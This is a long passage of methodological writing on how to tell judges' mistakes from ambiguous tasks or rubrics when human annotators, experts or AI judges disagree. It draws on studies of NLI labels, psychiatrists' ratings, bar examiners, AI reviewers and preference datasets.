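In an oversight experiment, the coders shouldn't know which verdict came from the overseer and which is the reference answer. A coder who knows may favour the expert and call the overseer's equally defensible verdict a mistake. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), people reviewing possible errors in medical answers similarly aren't told whether a human annotator or an AI judge flagged the case. Removing names may not be enough, since an AI judge's explanations often have a recognisable style. To check this, researchers can ask the coders to guess which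 explanation is the overseer's and see whether they do better than chance.

### Checking the coders

Coders can disagree too. If two coders each sort the 60 splits into three groups, for example, researchers should measure their agreement before the coders discuss any cases.

| | Coder 1 | Coder 2 | Both coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different readings | 42 | 45 | 40 |
| Error | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| Other or unclear | 3 | 3 | 1 |

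The two coders agree on 51 of the 60 splits, or 85%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.64. Reporting the range as well is more informative. Both coders attribute 40 splits to different readings, and at least one does so for 47. The estimate from the control items was about 46, which is within that range.

High agreement between the coders would not prove that their codes are right, because both might accept any fluent explanation as a reasonable reading. Control items with settled answers can test for this, because when judges split on one, at least one of them is mistaken. If the coders attribute some of those splits to different readings, they are probably excusing mistakes in the real reports too. The coders shouldn't know which items are controls.

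### Four annotators return to their labels

Weber-Genzel and colleagues carried out the fullest version of this design. Their four annotators were Master's students in computational linguistics and the study's first author. For each of 500 pairs of sentences, they decided whether the second sentence followed from the first (entailment), conflicted with it (contradiction) or did neither (neutral). They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, which produced 1,933 explanations.

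At least a month later, the same four annotators saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names. They marked whether each explanation made sense for its label, answering yes, no or "I don't know", for a total of 7,732 judgments. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, which comes to roughly 20 minutes of combined work per pair.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still endorses their own explanation for it. In one example pair, the first sentence says newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second says they can cost as much as $5. In the table, "own" marks an annotator's verdict on their own explanation.

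| Label and explanation | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment: a newspaper costs 5 dollars | No | No | No | No (own) |
| Neutral: the text says how low the price may be, not how high | Yes (own) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neutral: the text gives no maximum | Yes | Yes | Yes (own) | Yes |
| Contradiction: the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | No | No (own) | Yes | Yes |

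Entailment counts as an error because Annotator 4 no longer endorsed it and nobody else did. Contradiction also counts as an error because Annotator 2 withdrew it, although two of the other three annotators thought the explanation made sense. Annotator 2 may have noticed on the second look that "as low as" sets no upper limit, or may have given way after seeing that two colleagues had chosen neutral. The second round didn't ask for reasons, so the answers fit both accounts.

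In another pair, the first sentence says that students of human misery can "savor" its sadness, and the second says that they will be delighted by it. One annotator chose contradiction, arguing that "savor" means to understand, not to enjoy, but later rejected that explanation, apparently correcting a false belief. Two annotators finally accepted only the explanation for entailment, and the other two accepted only the explanations for neutral. This remaining split looks more like a difference in interpretation, though one of the two who now favoured entailment had originally chosen neutral.

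Across the 500 pairs, agreement (alpha) was 0.35 for the original labels, 0.50 after the annotators withdrew some of their own labels, and 0.69 after peer review. These figures don't measure the share of disagreement caused by error. Self-review deletes labels without replacing them. For example, two of the four annotators withdrew their labels for the "savor" pair, so the second calculation uses only the other two labels for that pair. Peer review keeps an explanation only if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. This removes many minority views, whether or not they are mistaken, so agreement is bound to rise.

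Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that 188 pairs, or 37.6%, contained a self-identified error. This figure seems to count every pair with at least one explanation that its author no longer endorsed. Under the stricter definition, only 129 of the 878 different labels were errors, so at most 129 pairs (26%) could contain one. Some of the unendorsed explanations weren't clearly rejected, because answering "I don't know" also counted as not endorsing. The pairs came from a collection of sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so neither figure is an estimate for ordinary material.

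Colleagues' opinions only partly predicted which of their own labels annotators would withdraw. Of the 100 labels with the least support from colleagues, 47 were errors by the strict definition, compared with about 15 expected by chance. GPT-4 scored the explanations in a similar way, and 46 of its 100 lowest-ranked labels were errors. Most of the other labels in both lists belonged to pairs with more than one valid label. An AI model could therefore help pick out verdicts for a second look, but treating every verdict it ranks low as a mistake would misclassify many reasonable readings.

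The study has no comparison group that reviewed its own explanations without seeing anyone else's, so it can't separate mistakes annotators would have noticed by themselves from views they gave up after reading their colleagues' reasons. The procedure for the supplier reports therefore has judges review their own explanations and read their colleagues' in separate steps.

### Three psychiatrists and a rubric

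Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, used interviews to explain a much larger gap between judges. After a 90-minute group practice session, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They scored each response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on the eight criteria in a rubric.

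The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which here is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight criteria, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. After the rating, they interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and concluded that the disagreement came from incompatible clinical frameworks and not from measurement error. One psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether a response would lead the person to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context.

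The best evidence for this comes from the criterion with the lowest agreement, whether a response makes the AI system's limits clear. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Psychiatrist A gave a 4. In the interview, Psychiatrist C described giving a high score only when the response said outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy. These different rules explain the scores well.

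However, the rubric could contribute to this split. A score of 4 requires a clear statement of the AI system's role and a recommendation to seek care when needed. A score of 2 is for responses that lack a disclaimer and stray into diagnosis or treatment plans. A response that recommends a doctor but has no disclaimer and makes no diagnosis fits neither description. Judge A seems to have overlooked the requirement for a role statement or read it loosely, while Judge C may have given a 2 to responses that never strayed into diagnosis. The split could therefore involve specification ambiguity, judging error or both, as well as a difference in values.

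Jafari and colleagues argue that adjudication would force one of the experts to abandon a clinical philosophy. But a psychiatrist can apply a rule without thinking it is the best one. If the rubric set the score for a response with no disclaimer, A and C might agree on the scores while still disagreeing about what an AI system ought to tell patients.

The study had few ways of detecting mistakes. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves, a limit Jafari and colleagues acknowledge. The interview guide included a question about why ratings differed, with a prompt to reconsider them, so a psychiatrist could have withdrawn a rating. But each had given 2,880 ratings, far too many to revisit in an hour. The published codes for the transcripts cover the psychiatrists' philosophy, priorities, strategy, handling of ambiguity,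 biases and values. None covers a misread response or a misapplied rubric, and the paper reports no withdrawn ratings.

Some of the statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Alpha for the criterion about limits was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as one psychiatrist systematically scoring high when the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative just because one judge is consistently stricter than another. If one judge gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1. Jafari and colleagues also present C's high scores for harm as part of a coherent outlook, in which C saw the responses as both more harmful and less helpful. But a 5 for harm in the rubric means that no harm is foreseeable, so C rated the responses as safer than the other two psychiatrists did, unless C used the scale backwards, which would be an error.

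The interviews are therefore evidence that the psychiatrists applied different rules on one criterion, but they don't show that differences in framework explain the low agreement on all eight criteria. The psychiatrists would have had a better chance of finding mistakes if they had been shown a random sample of their own ratings a month later, along with the rubric.

### Cases that discussion can and can't settle

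*Adjudication* is a second stage in which the same judges or another person review conflicting verdicts. It can improve accuracy when a task has a right answer. In *Cicero* (2019), online workers argued about their answers in live conversations. Their accuracy on a task about relations stated in text rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for earlier systems that showed workers arguments that didn't address their own reasoning.

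Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, had workers discuss cases from two tasks, one with objective answers and one subjective. Whether they settled a case depended on how far apart they were at first, why they disagreed, and how much and how well they discussed it. A case left unresolved might therefore have been settled with more time or better arguments.

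Discussion can also resolve a split caused by an unclear brief and fail to resolve one caused by a mistake, so the outcome alone doesn't show the cause. Judge A could persuade Judge B that a supplier report needs a recommendation, although the brief never required one. Or Judge B could keep insisting, wrongly, that leases aren't debts. A record of the discussion therefore has to include what changed a judge's mind. Changing a verdict because of a figure in the accounts is evidence of a mistake, while changing it because of an argument about what the client probably wanted suggests that the brief was unclear.

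Adjudicators also need a way to say that a case has no single answer, or every ambiguous case will look like an error by one of the judges. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, gave both the judges and the adjudicator this option. Two of four cancer specialists independently answered each of 500 questions about patients' records, and could abstain if the records didn't clearly support an answer. They agreed on an answer to 326. A senior haematologist settled another 143, and the study excluded the last 31 because either both specialists or the haematologist had abstained.

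The haematologist also coded the 143 settled cases.

| Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Interchangeable answers, such as different abbreviations | 39.2% |
| A mistake or omission that would not change a clinical decision | 36.4% |
| Different conclusions that would change the patient's management | 8.4% |
| Ambiguous question or evidence | 7.0% |
| One specialist abstained | 5.6% |
| Both right, at different levels of detail | 3.5% |

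More than two-fifths of these cases were barely disagreements, so it makes sense to check for differences in format before looking for deeper causes. The 7.0% for ambiguity is harder to interpret because that code covers both questions with more than one defensible interpretation and records with too little information, which have different remedies. The code for clinically important differences describes their consequences but not their cause, so it could include both mistakes and differences in interpretation. The table leaves out the 31 excluded questions, some of which may also have been ambiguous.

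One person assigned all these codes, and nobody checked them. A second specialist recoded a sample of the AI system's answers that differed from the reference answers, with a kappa of 0.667, but that doesn't show how reliable the codes for the specialists' disagreements are. The haematologist had also drafted the questions, so when one was ambiguous he may have seen only the meaning he intended. When he later compared the AI system's answers with the reference answers, he found 11 cases where the reference answer was wrong and the system was right.

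*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates missing information from unclear rules. Its experts apply content moderation policies to images with text. They first record what the image and text show, then decide which rules apply, and finally ask whether those rules determine an outcome. If a missing fact about the audience or the purpose could change the outcome, the case is "underdetermined". If the policy allows incompatible interpretations that the experts can't resolve, they remove the case.

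Of the final 2,166 cases, 1,248 were underdetermined, but this isn't a natural rate because the researchers had sought out such cases. They removed 86 cases during the review for ambiguity, mismatched images or other problems. Removing unclear cases makes a cleaner test of AI models, but a study of ambiguity has to keep and count them. Experts adjudicated cases on which four runs, two from each of two AI models, did not all agree. They checked only a sample of 300 unanimous cases, so they could easily have missed unclear cases that both models read the same way.

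*AcuityBench* (2026) adjudicates 217 disputed cases of medical urgency with a prompt that asks what separates the competing answers and what information would settle the matter. The replies can help identify the cause of a disagreement. If judges disagreed about a supplier report, the reply "the latest accounts" would point to missing information, while "whether a recommendation is compulsory" would point to an unclear brief. The prompt also presents the case before the earlier ratings, so that the adjudicator reads the evidence first.

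### Invented reasons and borrowed opinions

A judge's explanation may not be the real reason for the verdict. If Judge B skimmed past the haulage firm's debt, B might later say that a single wrong figure doesn't matter when the rest of the analysis is good. B's mistake would then sound like an interpretation of the instructions. Judges who write their explanations along with their verdicts have less time to invent such a defence, and if B's original explanation didn't mention the debt, the later claim would be doubtful. The original explanation still wouldn't prove what B was thinking. Researchers can test whether a claimed interpretation predicts the judge's verdicts on other reports.

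Asking for reasons can also change the verdicts. A judge who has to name the figures behind a verdict will probably check them more carefully, so judges may make fewer mistakes in the study than in ordinary work. Researchers could detect a large effect of this kind by collecting explanations for a random half of the reports and comparing the disagreement rates of the two halves.

In a face-to-face discussion, a junior analyst may defer to a senior colleague's reading of the brief, and the record will show a corrected mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed names to reduce this pressure, though people in a group of four may still recognise one another's writing. Moll and colleagues avoided deference in the first answers by having specialists answer separately, but one senior doctor then had the final say, so the reference answer still depended on one person's reading.

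Judges may also give way to the majority. Jafari and colleagues worry that long discussions among experts would measure conformity instead of independent judgment. This is a fair objection to using the final consensus as evidence, but researchers can still use adjudication if they keep the original verdicts and ask judges why they made each change. Judge B's withdrawal counts as a corrected mistake if B can point to the £20 million in the accounts. If Judge A withdraws a fail because "everyone else passed it", the coders should record the cause as unclear.

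AI judges can reach a false consensus too. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes three AI agents answering a question about the shape of a skull. Two took a sign to mean that a bone had rotated right, and the third took the same sign to mean that it had rotated left, yet all three chose the same wrong answer. One agent then reviewed the discussion and reported that every analysis supported that answer, without mentioning the contradiction. Comparing only the answers would have shown perfect agreement, so researchers should also collect and compare explanations for some of the 140 supplier reports on which Judges A and B agree.

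## Agreement among judges who read the task the same way

If judges record how they interpreted the task, researchers can compare disagreement rates between outputs whose judges stated the same interpretation and outputs whose judges stated different ones. If differences in interpretation cause most disagreements, judges who share an interpretation should seldom disagree.

### Sorting the reports by stated reading

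Suppose Judges A and B record, for each supplier report, whether they treated a recommendation as required or optional. Their recorded readings match on 60% of the reports.

| | Same stated reading | Different stated readings | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Splits | 17 | 43 | 60 |
| Disagreement rate | 14% | 54% | 30% |

The overall rate is the weighted average of the other two: 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 54% = 30%. The judges don't disagree on every report in the middle column, because different readings often lead to the same verdict. For example, a careful report that ends with a recommendation passes under both readings.

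If the judges had split on 14% of all 200 reports, there would have been 28 splits instead of 60. The extra 32 can be attributed to differences in reading only if the 80 reports were otherwise as easy to agree on as the 120.

### Why 14% isn't the error rate

The 14% is the rate at which two judges disagreed, not the rate at which one judge made mistakes. If mistakes caused all 17 disagreements and the judges erred independently at the same rate, each would be wrong about 7.6% of the time.

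Some of the 17 splits may not come from mistakes. The control items suggested an error rate of 5%, which would split the judges on about 11 of the 120 reports. The other six splits could be due to chance, or the judges could differ in ways their stated readings don't show. Both may say that a recommendation is compulsory, but A may want a clear yes or no while B accepts "we found no cause for concern". They may also differ over how strictly to read "financially sound", which nobody asked them about. If the 5% is right, the control-item formula gives about 7 conflicts between readings among these 120 reports and 44 among the other 80.

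The 120 reports may also be easier to judge than the other 80. A short report on a healthy firm raises few questions of interpretation and leaves little room for mistakes, while a muddled one may both lead judges to read the task differently and make its errors harder to spot. If the judges would have split on 25% of the other 80 reports even with a shared reading, 37 splits would have remained (17 + 20), and differences in reading would account for 23 of the 60 splits, not 32.

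Judges may also invent a reading to fit their verdict. If that made their readings seem to differ on 10 of the reports they disagreed on, they actually shared a reading on 130 reports and disagreed on 27 of those, or 21%. Asking judges how they read the task before they start judging avoids this problem, but they may not stick to that reading, and the question may alert them to an ambiguity they would have missed.

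Shared mistakes work in the other direction, because they cause no splits and so don't show up in the 14%.

### Assigning readings at random

Researchers can assign readings to judges instead of asking how they read the task. For each report, they toss a separate coin for each judge to decide whether that judge must treat a recommendation as compulsory or optional. The two judges then have the same reading on about half the reports and different readings on the rest. The tosses are unrelated to how hard a report is or which verdict a judge prefers, so if the judges disagree sufficiently more often when their readings differ, this supports the claim that the different readings caused the extra disagreements. Sorting reports by the judges' stated readings shows only that different readings and disagreements tend to occur together.

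Randomly assigning readings can't show how often judges would differ if they chose their own. Even if every judge naturally treated recommendations as optional, assigning the stricter reading to half the judges would create disagreements. To measure how much of the original 30% would disappear, researchers have to compare the original brief with one that gives both judges the same reading, as in the randomised clarification described earlier.

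Some judges won't follow their assigned reading. Researchers should still group the reports by assigned reading, because dropping those judges' verdicts could leave one group with an easier set of reports. People may also find it hard to switch readings between reports, so it may be better to assign each person one reading for the whole batch. An AI judge can apply both readings to every report in separate runs.

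### Twelve ways to read a rule

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, assigned AI judges ways of reading rules, based on the principles that courts use to interpret statutes. The judges decided whether chatbot responses complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The main test set contained 5,000 real conversations from the WildChat collection.

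He and colleagues define a reasonable interpreter as one whose reading relies on the rule's text, has a legal or practical justification, and leads to verdicts through consistent reasoning. They represent these interpreters with twelve instructions, such as reading a rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. They then measure disagreement with *entropy*:

*D* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

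Here *p*(*y*) is the share of interpreters who give verdict *y*. For yes-or-no verdicts, entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. Among twelve interpreters, one dissenter gives an entropy of 0.41 and four give 0.92.

He and colleagues treat entropy as an approximate measure of a rule's ambiguity. But entropy can also rise when a judge misapplies its instruction, so it separates ambiguity from error only if the judges apply their readings correctly.

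To reduce this disagreement, He and colleagues tried two methods, the first of which was to limit how the models could interpret the rules. Five open models first judged the conversations with no instruction on how to read the rules, and they disagreed more than half the time on 20 of the 56 rules. For the five rules with the highest entropy, the researchers then gave all the models the same instruction, and repeated this with each of the twelve instructions. On all five rules, entropy was highest or nearly highest without an instruction.

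The benefit of the instructions depended on the rule. Most instructions helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user. With a rule that responses must show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", only one instruction lowered entropy on disputed conversations more than it raised entropy on undisputed ones.

The same models judged the same conversations each time, so easier material can't explain the improvement. However, the five rules were the ones with the most disagreement under the original prompt, so almost any new prompt might have produced slightly less disagreement. A placebo instruction would have shown how much less. The remaining disagreement wasn't necessarily error, because two models told to read "caution" broadly can still take it to mean different things.

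The twelve instructions can miss much of the disagreement between models. In more than 85% of conversations, the five models did not all agree on a rule about recognising universal equality. Yet when one of those models applied different instructions to the rule, its average entropy never rose above 0.029, the lowest maximum for any of the 56 rules. The models may have disagreed about whether a response on an unrelated topic, such as cooking, has to mention equality at all, and telling them to read the rule narrowly or broadly might not settle that. Some may simply have made mistakes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of instructions was subjective.

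The instructions can also show how a model reads a rule without relying on the model's own account. He and colleagues took conversations where the narrow and broad instructions led a model to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict the model gave without an instruction. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though most favoured narrow ones on a few rules.

The second way to reduce entropy was to rewrite the rules. For this, a single model played all twelve interpreters, and the researchers worked on the five rules the interpreters disagreed on most. The table summarises the best of the revisions that most human reviewers thought had kept the original meaning.

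| A response must originally... | After revision, it must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation and property | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
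| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These results come from the 5,000 test conversations, which were not used in the rewriting. But judges may agree partly because the rule is less demanding. For example, a recipe that never mentions torture clearly doesn't promote it, though it doesn't oppose it either.

Other revisions changed the rules much more. One method, which had no penalty for large edits, turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety. Judges might well agree on whether a response contains a song, but, as He and colleagues recognise, their method doesn't guarantee that the revised rules match the rule-maker's intent.

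### An omitted citation in a bar examination

Researchers can also compare items that the rubric settles with items it leaves open. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 AI judges scored the same 15 answers from 0 to 10. Five candidates, one of them an AI, had each answered three questions. Every judge had the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the candidate's answer.

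Under the regulation, a score depends on both the correctness of the conclusion and the quality of the reasoning. An answer with a correct conclusion scores 0 to 1 if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good. The regulation has no rule for answers that reach the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law, as three answers to the second question did.

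| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Three main AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 to 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 to 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 to 6 |

Agreement (alpha) was much lower on that question, but only among the examiners.

| | Three examiners | Three main AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 answers | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| Ten answers to the other two questions | 0.75 | 0.75 |
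| Five answers to the second question | −0.34 | 0.68 |

The examiners' different readings explain this pattern well. On the other 12 answers, Examiner A's average was 5.5, not far below B's 6.25 and C's 6.08, so A's general severity can't explain gaps of four to seven points. Three of the five answers to the second question had the omission, and leaving out just those three raises the examiners' alpha to 0.73.

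No AI judge consistently scored the three answers as Examiner A did. The closest was GPT-5.4 Nano, which gave two of them 1 and 0.5 but the third 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues place 22 of the 26 AI judges with B and C because they averaged at least 5 on these answers. That threshold is low. A 5 or 6 means acceptable reasoning, while most of B's and C's scores meant good reasoning, so some AI judges may have followed a third reading. The evidence that the AI judges didn't use A's reading is therefore stronger than the evidence that they used B and C's.

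The three main AI judges all mentioned the missing section every time, but they still agreed fairly well with one another. A researcher who used only those judges could easily have concluded that the regulation was clear.

The study is small for such a general claim. The evidence of ambiguity comes from three answers with the same omission, and the 95% interval for the examiners' overall alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. That interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of answers but not from the choice of examiners. Only one of the three examiners, Examiner A, held the minority view, so the true share of examiners who hold it could be from about 1% to 91%. Using 26 AI judges doesn't make up for having three examiners, and many of the models come from the same few companies.

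The examiners also scored each answer only once, so A might have given a different score on another day. At least one score, C's 6.5, looks like a slip. It falls between the ranges for acceptable and good reasoning, so the regulation doesn't allow it under either reading.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues defined the two readings by the ranges of the examiners' scores. Some of the agreement is therefore circular, because judges grouped by similar scores are bound to agree. Examiners B and C had an alpha of 0.76 across all 15 answers, but that isn't independent evidence that they read the regulation the same way. A rule that each examiner wrote down before grading would be better evidence.

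### Judging a narrow claim or a wider concern

In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers. They had no calibration session beforehand. For 908 of the criticisms, two scientists independently judged whether the criticism was correct and, if so, how significant it was.

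The pairs agreed about correctness on 85.8% of the criticisms. On the 743 that both judges considered correct, they agreed about significance only 59.9% of the time. The significance scale had three levels, which gave the judges more ways to disagree, but the result shows that judges who agree at one step of a task can still disagree at the next.

When GPT-5.4 judged the same criticisms, it rejected 41 that both scientists had accepted. Kim and colleagues attribute these cases to the model treating a partial answer in the reviewed paper as refuting the whole criticism. For example, one reviewer complained that a paper lacked an ablation study, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. GPT-5.4 called this incorrect because the paper did compare several versions of its system. Both scientists accepted the criticism because those comparisons didn't isolate the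 contribution of each type of information. GPT-5.4 assessed whether the study was missing, while the scientists assessed the wider concern that the paper hadn't proved its point.

Kim and colleagues count all 41 cases as errors by the AI judge, but the scientists' form could be read in two ways. Its question was whether the main point of the criticism was correct, yet its "Not Correct" option covered any criticism with at least one incorrect component. A judge who followed the wording of that option could reasonably reject the complaint about the ablation study.

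Other cases look more like mistakes. One reviewer asked for a paper's sample sizes to be reported in a consistent place. GPT-5.4 rejected the criticism because the paper usually gave them in the text, but usually doing so doesn't meet even the literal request for consistency.

As in the bar examination, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the experts. Two AI judges gave the same rating for significance 85% to 89% of the time, while an AI judge and a scientist did so 54% to 65% of the time. Kim and colleagues have no direct evidence about whose standard is better.

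Telling the judge which reading to use could help separate differences in interpretation from mistakes in the 41 cases. Researchers could have GPT-5.4 judge each criticism twice, once by its literal claim and once by its wider concern. If it accepted the complaint about the ablation study only when judging by the wider concern, the judges probably disagreed originally because they read the task differently. If it still rejected the request about sample sizes both times, a mistake would be the more likely cause.

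## How much annotation disagreement comes from ambiguous items

When only two judges assess each report, they can disagree because one of them made a mistake. Some language datasets have 50 or 100 labels per item, so researchers can check whether the labels are still divided when one person's mistake has little effect.

Most of this work uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) gives an example in which a speaker complains that a venue isn't large enough and says that about 40,000 people squeezed into it. Three of five annotators thought it followed that the venue "doesn't hold many people", and the other two thought that contradicted the speaker. The venue may be small for a stadium, but 40,000 is a lot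 of people in one place. "Many" is vague in the same way as "financially sound", so both answers are reasonable.

### Whether a split survives more labels

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested whether disagreement among annotators is just noise around one right answer. The researchers took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets. Fifty online workers rated each pair on a sliding scale from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). After the researchers removed unreliable workers and unusable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

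If everyone sees the same answer and differs only through carelessness or imprecision, the ratings should form one peak, wider for harder pairs. Two opposing views should produce two peaks. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held out ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single peak and one that could have several. They then compared how well the models predicted the held-out ratings. When the second model found extra peaks, its predictions were usually better, so the peaks weren't just accidents of a small sample. About 20% of the pairs had a second peak that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. In one of these, people disagreed about whether swatting something always means hitting it forcefully.

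The 20% is a share of pairs, not of disagreements. Judges also disagreed about pairs whose scores had one peak, and some of that disagreement may have come from ambiguity. For example, if judges set slightly different thresholds for "financially sound", their scores might spread out around one peak instead of forming two.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per item. Two of its three parts contain only sentence pairs on which just three of the original five labels agreed. Some clear pairs split this way by chance. If each annotator mislabels a clear pair 10% of the time, exactly two of five will be wrong on about 7% of clear pairs. With 100 labels, those pairs should show a large majority.

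Most of the pairs that split the original five annotators still had no clear consensus when 100 people labeled them. In the part of ChaosNLI that Jiang and de Marneffe used, only 289 of the 1,599 pairs (18%) had more than 80 votes for one label, and 604 (38%) had no label with as many as 60. Having only five annotators therefore can't explain most of the original splits.

Collecting more labels can rule out chance as the cause of a split, but not a mistake that many judges share. If 40% of judges believe that leases aren't debts, a supplier report that omits leases will split them about 60 to 40, however many judges assess it, and their scores may even form two peaks. Jiang and de Marneffe describe a sentence pair that looks like a real case. The first sentence says that something sounds convincing in the mouths of the white townsfolk of Salisbury, and the second says that the townsfolk think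 it sounds convincing. The first doesn't say who finds it convincing, yet 68 of 100 annotators thought the second followed from it. Jiang and de Marneffe found that people tend to accept an inference when the two sentences share many words. The ChaosNLI annotators had passed several rounds of screening and training, so this habit isn't limited to careless workers.

Missing context could also cause a stable split, but adding context increased disagreement in an experiment by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski. They replaced one word in sentences from Wikipedia and asked whether the new sentence followed from the original. People saw only the two words, the two sentences, or the new sentence with the whole original paragraph. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 with words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with paragraphs. For instance, people mostly agreed that "boating" might or might not imply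 "picnicking", but they split after reading about boating on a particular canal. Longer texts take more effort to read, which could make ratings more variable. But if people had disagreed because they filled in missing details differently, the extra context should have reduced the disagreement.

### Looking for causes in the sentences

Jiang and de Marneffe examined 510 disputed pairs and identified a possible cause of disagreement in 499. They group their ten categories of causes into three classes, based on an earlier framework by Aroyo and Welty that separates the item, the instructions and the annotators.

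| Class | Example | Share of the 499 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain sentence meaning | Does nodding at a remark mean agreeing with it? | 70% |
| Underspecified guidelines | Do both sentences refer to the same time? | 24% |
| Annotator behaviour | Annotators accept a small unsupported addition, such as "said the report" | 13% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. Only the second class, underspecified guidelines, is clearly specification ambiguity, but its boundary with the first is uncertain. In the example about nodding, 63 annotators thought the agreement followed and 35 chose neutral. The two groups may have understood the sentence the same way but disagreed about whether a probable conclusion was enough, which the guidelines could have settled. Probable conclusions are a factor in 37% of the pairs. Counting these pairs as underspecified guidelines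 would raise that class from 24% to 58%.

The method was also unlikely to find judging errors. The coders looked for features of the sentences that could divide people, and they didn't ask the annotators for their reasons. They had no category for slips, so they would have counted a careless label on a pair with a vague word as uncertain meaning. A possible cause also doesn't always lead to much disagreement. Of the pairs whose answer depended on a particular word's meaning, 18% got the same label from at least 80 of 100 annotators. The coders agreed fairly well about which causes applied (alpha 0.69), but that doesn't remove either problem.

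An average of 84 out of 100 annotators chose the same label for the 11 pairs in which the coders found no source of disagreement. These pairs resemble control items, so the other 16 votes give a rough idea of how often people err on clear items. But 11 pairs are too few for a good estimate, and they may be harder than most because they all came from a set chosen for disagreement.

Researchers have produced many other lists of causes. They overlap in their broad categories and differ in the details, as Xu and colleagues observe. In their survey of toxicity ratings, Zhang and colleagues describe two of them:

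- Uma and colleagues list errors and interface problems, vague annotation schemes, ambiguity, item difficulty and subjectivity.
- Sandri and colleagues list sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity.

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reports that Sandri and colleagues found subjectivity to be the main cause of disagreement about offensive language. But none of the Sandri study's four main categories covers unclear instructions, and Jiang and de Marneffe have no category for annotators' slips, so neither study can measure how much disagreement its missing cause produces.

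*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) replaces the term "uncertainty in sentence meaning" with "ambiguity in sentence meaning" and argues that language models should represent the different interpretations. That may be a sensible goal for a model, but the new term adds no evidence about why annotators disagreed.

Zhang and colleagues also separate reducible disagreement, which shrinks when raters have more context, expertise or time, from irreducible disagreement, which doesn't. Researchers can test this distinction directly, but it isn't the same as the distinction between error and ambiguity. For example, telling two judges whether a supplier report needs a recommendation would reduce their disagreement even if neither had made a mistake.

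### Comparisons of AI responses

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for causes of disagreement in two datasets where people judged pairs of AI responses to the same prompt. In MultiPref, four annotators chose between the responses in each pair, while in HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response for overall helpfulness. After the researchers left out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, annotators favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

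The researchers developed their categories on 100 of these split pairs from each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each to check their agreement, which was moderate (alpha 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2).

| Possible cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
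| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: the AI system's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
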